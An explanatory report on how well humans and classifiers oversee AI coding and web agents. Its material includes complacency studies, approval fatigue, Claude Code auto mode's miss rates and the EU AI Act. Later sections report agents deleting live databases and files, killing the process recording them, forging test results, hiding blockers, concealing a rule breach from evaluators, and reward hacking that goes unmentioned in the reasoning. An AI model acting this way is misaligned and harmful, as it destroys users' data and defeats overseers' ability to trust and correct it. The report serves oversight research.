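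*Wink* (2026) describes a live trial in which a monitor for coding agents ran on half of a company's traffic for 15 days and was switched off for the other half. The researchers measured recovery in 10,554 runs where the monitor had stepped in. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a language model counted a run as recovered if the problem did not return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. The recovery rate can't show how much the monitor helped, since some of the agents would have recovered anyway, as a third did in the Sentry experiment. Measuring the monitor's effect requires comparing the two halves of the traffic.

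Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without intervention, before switching on a monitor. The results may not carry over to other agents or kinds of work. A pilot of this size also becomes less informative as agents improve. If an agent fails only 5% of its tasks, 100 tasks will contain about five failures, too few to tell whether the monitor would prevent most of them or hardly any.

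## Do people keep checking an agent that usually recovers?

Monitors miss some mistakes and raise false alarms, so a person still has to judge the alarms and catch the mistakes they miss. As an agent gets better at fixing its own errors, that person spends more of their time watching work that needs no help. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in factories and cockpits, where automatic controls left people with little to do until something went wrong.

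### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked mainly at industrial plants where a machine ran the process and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a year may have become a novice again, and has to take over when the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

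The operator also needs to know what is going on. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in at once can't do that. A person who opens an agent's run six hours in because of an alarm is in much the same position.

Citing laboratory research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

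Bainbridge pointed out that when an automatic controller compensates for a growing fault, it also hides the fault until it is too large to control. Similarly, an agent that keeps working around a faulty data source may deliver acceptable results until a workaround fails. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual changes and fail obviously. For an agent, this could mean reporting its repairs as well as its results.

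Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most training for the people who oversee them. Bainbridge also warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The same objection might apply to the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, although overseers may not mind if the software reveals each error straight afterwards.

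### A test of complacency

Bainbridge's paper argued from earlier research. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

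The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than the other group. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

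Like the people in this experiment, people who use agents usually have other work. In interviews for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of 12 people who had tried a web-browsing agent wanted to leave it running while they did something else. But the simulator's malfunctions were much simpler than an agent's mistakes. Overseeing an agent may mean reading code or checking a claim against its source, so even someone with no other work could miss a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that attention drifts when people share it between tasks, but it doesn't measure how many of an agent's mistakes they would catch.

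### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of how people supervise agents at work, used data from its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in over 40%.

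More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps better. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may be better at judging when to intervene. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

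The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that people check less. Users who approve everything automatically no longer see a request before each action, and one extra interruption in every 25 turns may not make up for that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the result by saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions per turn are also hard to interpret when turns differ in length. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, a rate of 9% per turn means slightly fewer interruptions per action than the beginner's 5%.

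We can't tell from the study whether people keep checking an agent that usually recovers, because it doesn't show how many mistakes the agent made or how many of them people caught. Many interruptions weren't about mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. A user who never interrupts may be checking carefully and finding nothing wrong, or may not be checking at all.

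The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions bring a person back into the run when the agent is uncertain. They don't help with mistakes the agent hasn't detected, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

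### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Some (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The survey also found that 31.8% paid less attention once the agent had repeatedly proved reliable. One developer, interviewed separately, said that requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

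In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. The survey relies on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

Requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

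Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since nearly all the requests may be safe. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when they have a whole approach to consider.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice danger. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests, and so make up more of the later group.

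The testers had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The company that ran the study was about to replace manual approval with its own classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

### How many mistakes people catch

Three other experiments from 2026 measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes, and they also recorded the time it took.

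In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was right in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the visible checks but broke one of the task's requirements. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

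Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They ran their own checks in 65 cases, but in 23 of these the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. When they missed a defect, they were confident in the code 79% of the time. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the longer time includes the repair.

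Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, people don't get better at overseeing agents just by using them for a long time, and they would get worse at it if they lost the skill to do the work themselves.

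A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the simulator experiment, in which people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. An agent that usually recovers would show its overseer few visible failures to keep them alert.

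Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had produced, half of which were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard interface, in just under four minutes per answer. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 77% correctly and took about 12 seconds less.

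The new interface apparently didn't help them catch any more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The rows of green ticks beside each requirement may have reassured them, even when the agent had ticked a requirement wrongly.

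In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions during a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and spent 142 seconds doing so. A second group saw only ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven, and blocked 53.9% in 120 seconds. A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only 39.6% in 129 seconds, mostly because they set 81% of their rules to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since people may have welcomed an action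 they hadn't requested. The comparison with the third group is also less reliable because Yan assigned the last participants to it directly instead of at random.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in code | 39% | 10.8 minutes when fixed, 5.8 when missed |
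| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Wrong answers from a web agent | 54% | About 4 minutes per answer |
| Yan (approval of every action) | Actions the user had not requested | 59.6% | 142 seconds for 18 actions |

People did worst where problems were rarest. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, whereas half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study and 39% of the actions in Yan's were wrong. Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect this, but the tasks differ so much that it could be a coincidence. None of the four studies tested the idea directly by varying how often the agent went wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and all four did. They were also short, so they provide little evidence about someone who has supervised the same agent for months.

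Checking also takes more time per mistake caught as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a review takes four minutes and catches 54% of wrong results. If half of all results are wrong, the reviewer spends about 15 minutes for each mistake caught. If 2% are wrong, it takes more than six hours, even if the reviewer stays just as alert.

How much review an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

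### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. In August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

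A fast filter first checks whether an action might be dangerous. If so, the classifier reasons about it more carefully. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

In the engineering post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

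In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the later test with paid testers, the classifier did much better than the testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and let through only six that a tester had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

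Auto mode's miss rate depends on the actions tested. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand report on besthub.dev, describes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. The test covered four kinds of maintenance task and varied how specific the request was. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, which missed 70% of those that did. Without the original paper, these figures are a reason to test auto mode on other kinds of work but not a reliable estimate of its miss rate.

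The classifier is a better reviewer than someone who approves everything, but the engineering post says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who checks each action carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier also checks for dangerous actions rather than poor work, so it would approve code that ignores refunds, since that code doesn't endanger anything on the developer's computer.

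Auto mode therefore reduces how much people have to approve, but not how much work they have to check. It also recreates Bainbridge's problem of the sudden take-over. The decision goes back to a person after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as dangerous, and that person may not have looked at the run for hours.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

In the European Union, the AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself, since the category depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

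- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

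These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the start that the visible checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that showing overseers what they missed works better than a general warning. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how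 many mistakes overseers catch, but it would be hard to show that oversight is effective without doing so.

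## What self-correction leaves unrepaired

Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to halt a system or reverse its output. Neither helps much if an agent destroys something within seconds and no copy exists. Self-correction has the same limit, because an agent that notices such a mistake can only report it, and agents don't always report the problems they run into. An agent can also misunderstand its goal and correct its work to fit that misunderstanding.

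### Acts that can't be undone

Rahman and colleagues audited all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions, including those that solved the task. For each suspect action, a language model judged whether the task required it, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

The audit flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its own session. Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent was freeing up resources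 to keep going.

It is uncertain how common such actions are, because the two language models that judged the runs disagreed. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive act.

Of the 65 actions, 54% were on steps that the human annotators had labelled correct. The labels concern progress on the task, and deleting someone else's data may not hinder that. An agent that looks only for mistakes that threaten its task has no reason to reconsider such a step. A verifier trained on these labels, such as Scout, would have learned to approve many of these steps.

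Better self-correction may increase the number of irreversible acts in each run even if the rate per step stays the same, because the agent does more work before anyone looks at the result. About 49 of the 65 actions were irreversible, or roughly one for every 1,550 steps in the study. In the earlier example, an agent that errs on 1% of steps had a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 steps, or 693 steps if it repaired 90% of its errors. At one irreversible act per 1,550 steps, the chance of at least one would be about 4% in the shorter run and 36% in the longer one. The rate is very rough, since it comes from one judge and mostly from 2025 models, and unsafe actions may cluster in a few runs.

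An agent can cause damage while trying to fix a problem. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the company's cloud provider removed both the database and its backups. Farrant (2026) relates the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. Crane says the agent found a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the database, without asking for confirmation.

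The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses lost access to their bookings and customer records. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but confirmed the following Monday that the data were back. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but nobody could have counted on that when the agent deleted the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. This one does show that the model could recognise the mistake when asked, but by then the database was gone. The agent also listed the safety rules it had broken. One prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced it.

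An overseer who waits two or three steps to see whether an agent recovers would be too late in a case like this, because one step did all the damage. Slower deletions leave some time to react, but not much. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at an even pace, an overseer who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost nearly 5,000.

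Protection against such acts therefore has to be in place before the run. A list of forbidden commands isn't enough, since a search for known dangerous patterns would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit. Limiting what the agent can reach is safer. If the PocketOS backups had required a separate login that the agent didn't have, the call that deleted the database could not have deleted them too.

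Newer models may overstep less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The test is based on lessons from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

It is hard to know how far this carries over to real work, because GPT-6 Astra often recognises tests. The evaluation firm Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", Transformer reported. Even a true misbehaviour rate well below 1% would matter for an agent that can delete a company's records.

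### Repairs that go unreported

Some agents in Rahman and colleagues' study faked success. They wrote placeholder solutions, pretended a run had finished or forged a test result. Most of this happened in open-ended tasks that resembled scientific research, where no program checked the answer. The researchers hadn't anticipated this and found it among mistakes that fitted none of their 88 categories.

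Agents can also mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

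Suppose an agent has to add up sales from four regions and can't find the file for one of them. It might use last year's figure for that region and continue. This may be a sensible way to keep the run from stalling, and the user might accept the result, but a user who doesn't know about the substitution has no reason to question the total. The better an agent is at getting around obstacles, the more often its results will depend on decisions like this, and the more important it is for the agent to report them.

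Sometimes an agent's written reasoning shows that it intended to hide what it did. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent built from an official Google tutorial that received an unexpected response from a tool. According to the post, Gemini 3 recognised in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user and reasoned about what an evaluator would be able to see. Someone could have caught the concealment by reading the reasoning, but not from the answer alone. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such concealment is.

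Training can remove that evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

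| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of terms related to reward hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model mentioned shortcuts much less but apparently took more of them. If the features of its solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts it took, the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

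If developers reward reasoning that looks calm and free of errors, a model may learn to stop writing down its mistakes without making fewer of them. The model would then appear to notice fewer mistakes in studies that rely on what agents write, such as Rahman and colleagues', and an overseer would see fewer warnings.

The problem may be getting worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based partly on its tests of models before release. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, so the monitor loses information when the reasoning becomes shorter or less candid.

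Checks during and after a run can still catch many unreported repairs if they don't depend on the agent's account. The harness carries out every action, so it already has a record of each failed command, missing file and altered test. It can attach a list of these to the result, or have a separate model compare the list with the agent's report and write questions about anything left out. In the sales example, the list would include the failed attempt to open the fourth file. Rerunning the tests on a clean copy of the code would expose a forged pass.

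For such checks to work, somebody has to decide before the run which evidence will count as completion and put the record where the agent can't change it, since one agent in the audit killed the process that was recording it. The checks are weakest on open-ended research, where most of the faking occurred, because it is less clear what evidence a finished result should leave.

### Correcting towards the wrong goal

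An agent can compare its work only with the goal as it understands it. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up" a customer list, meaning merge duplicate entries, but the agent thinks it should delete inactive customers. A weak agent might get stuck on a locked record and stop with most of the list intact. A stronger agent finds a way around the lock, checks that no inactive customers remain, deletes two that it missed and reports success. Its corrections work as it intended, but each one leads it to delete more customers the user wanted to keep.

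Stronger self-correction may make a misread goal more harmful, because stalls and errors limit how far an agent gets whether or not its goal is right. In the Alex Turner run, the stall kept the agent from doing its job, but it also limited the effects to a renamed account and a misdirected message. Some obstacles are also deliberate. A locked record or a refused login may be the only sign that the agent is about to do something nobody wanted, and an agent that treats every obstacle as an error to fix will work around it.

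The reply is that the same ability should help an agent notice that it has misread the goal. An agent that checks its assumptions might see that some of the "inactive" customers have open orders, realise that the user can't have wanted to delete them, and ask. A more capable agent may also understand the request better from the start. A stall is also a poor safeguard, because it stops useful work and can leave a list half deleted.

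Both effects can be put into a simple example. Suppose an agent misreads 50 of every 1,000 tasks, and is equally likely to complete a task whether or not it has understood it. When it catches a misreading, it asks and then works towards the right goal:

| In 1,000 tasks, 50 of them misread | Completes 50%, catches no misreadings | Completes 90%, catches no misreadings | Completes 90%, catches 60% of misreadings |
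|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal achieved | 475 | 855 | 882 |
| Wrong goal achieved | 25 | 45 | 18 |
| Not completed | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong goal as a share of all failures | 5% | 31% | 15% |

If the agent gets better only at completing tasks, it achieves the wrong goal almost twice as often. To keep the number of runs that achieve the wrong goal at 25, it would have to catch about 44% of its misreadings. But in both right-hand columns, a larger share of the failures look like successes, and an overseer who has learned to look for stalls and error messages would miss these failures.

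Which effect is larger depends on whether agents question their basic understanding of a task as readily as they fix details. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly fixed details. Agents do ask for clarification, particularly on complex tasks, but only when they recognise that they are uncertain. Rahman and colleagues had a category for guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, and none of the 6,967 mistakes fell into it. This isn't very reassuring, because benchmark tasks usually have precise instructions and no user to ask.

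Better understanding also can't prevent every case in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, because sometimes the agent hasn't misunderstood. *Why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines why models satisfy a task's scoring without doing what the user wanted. In its experiments, DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. A model trying only to do what the user wanted would have less reason to respond to these things. An agent that games its tasks might use self-correction to improve its score rather than to serve the user.

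Tests with impossible tasks show how much a clear instruction helps. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives the share of cases in which two Claude models resorted to reward hacking, with and without an instruction not to:

| Model and task | No instruction | Told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
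| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, desktop tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction not to cheat helped Mythos Preview more than Opus 4.6, which did worse on desktop tasks when given it. This gives the reply some support, since the newer model cheated less and responded better to a clear statement of what the user wanted. But Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the programming problems after being told not to, and misunderstanding is unlikely to explain those cases.

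An agent can also start with the right goal and move away from it during a long run, which researchers call goal drift. Chen and colleagues call the opposite coherence, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single picture of the goal as that picture develops. The agent that deleted inactive customers was coherent by this definition, because it acted consistently on a picture of the goal that was wrong from the start.

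Rahman and colleagues' categories cover several forms of drift, including wandering off the task, adding work that nobody requested and no longer following an earlier constraint. Their two AI judges often disagreed about which specific category a mistake belonged to (a kappa of 0.30), so the study doesn't show how common each form is. Compaction is one likely cause of drift, since summaries often omit users' instructions about how to work and what to leave alone.

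Checks during a run are better at catching drift than misreading. The harness can keep the original request outside the agent's context, show it to the agent again after each compaction, and have a monitor compare recent actions with it. If the user asked the agent not to touch the billing records and it opens them 300 steps later, the conflict is clear from the text. But if the agent misreads "clean up the customer list" and makes a series of deletions, the monitor may well misread the request in the same way.

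Running the task several times and comparing the results would expose a misreading only if the agent didn't make it every time. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of tasks. If it does so at random on each attempt, two attempts will both be wrong on only about one task in 400. If it always misreads the same 5%, both attempts will be wrong on one task in 20, and their agreement will make the misreading look correct.

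Errors that survive self-correction may well be more systematic than the ones it removes. A random slip usually conflicts with something the agent can see, such as its plan or a failing test, but an agent that misreads its goal may see no conflict, because it bases its plan and tests on the same misreading. GPT-5 did often fail the same METR tasks on every attempt, but those results concern ability, not misread instructions.

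Only the user has the missing information, so the best time to get it is before the work starts. An agent could list a few records it would change and ask whether that is what the user meant. A user who saw three customers marked for deletion would notice the misreading at once, but might not if asked only to approve a plan to "clean up the customer list". Limiting the agent's permissions can reduce the harm from a misreading that gets past this step. If the agent can mark customers as inactive but can't delete them, the user could restore the list later.
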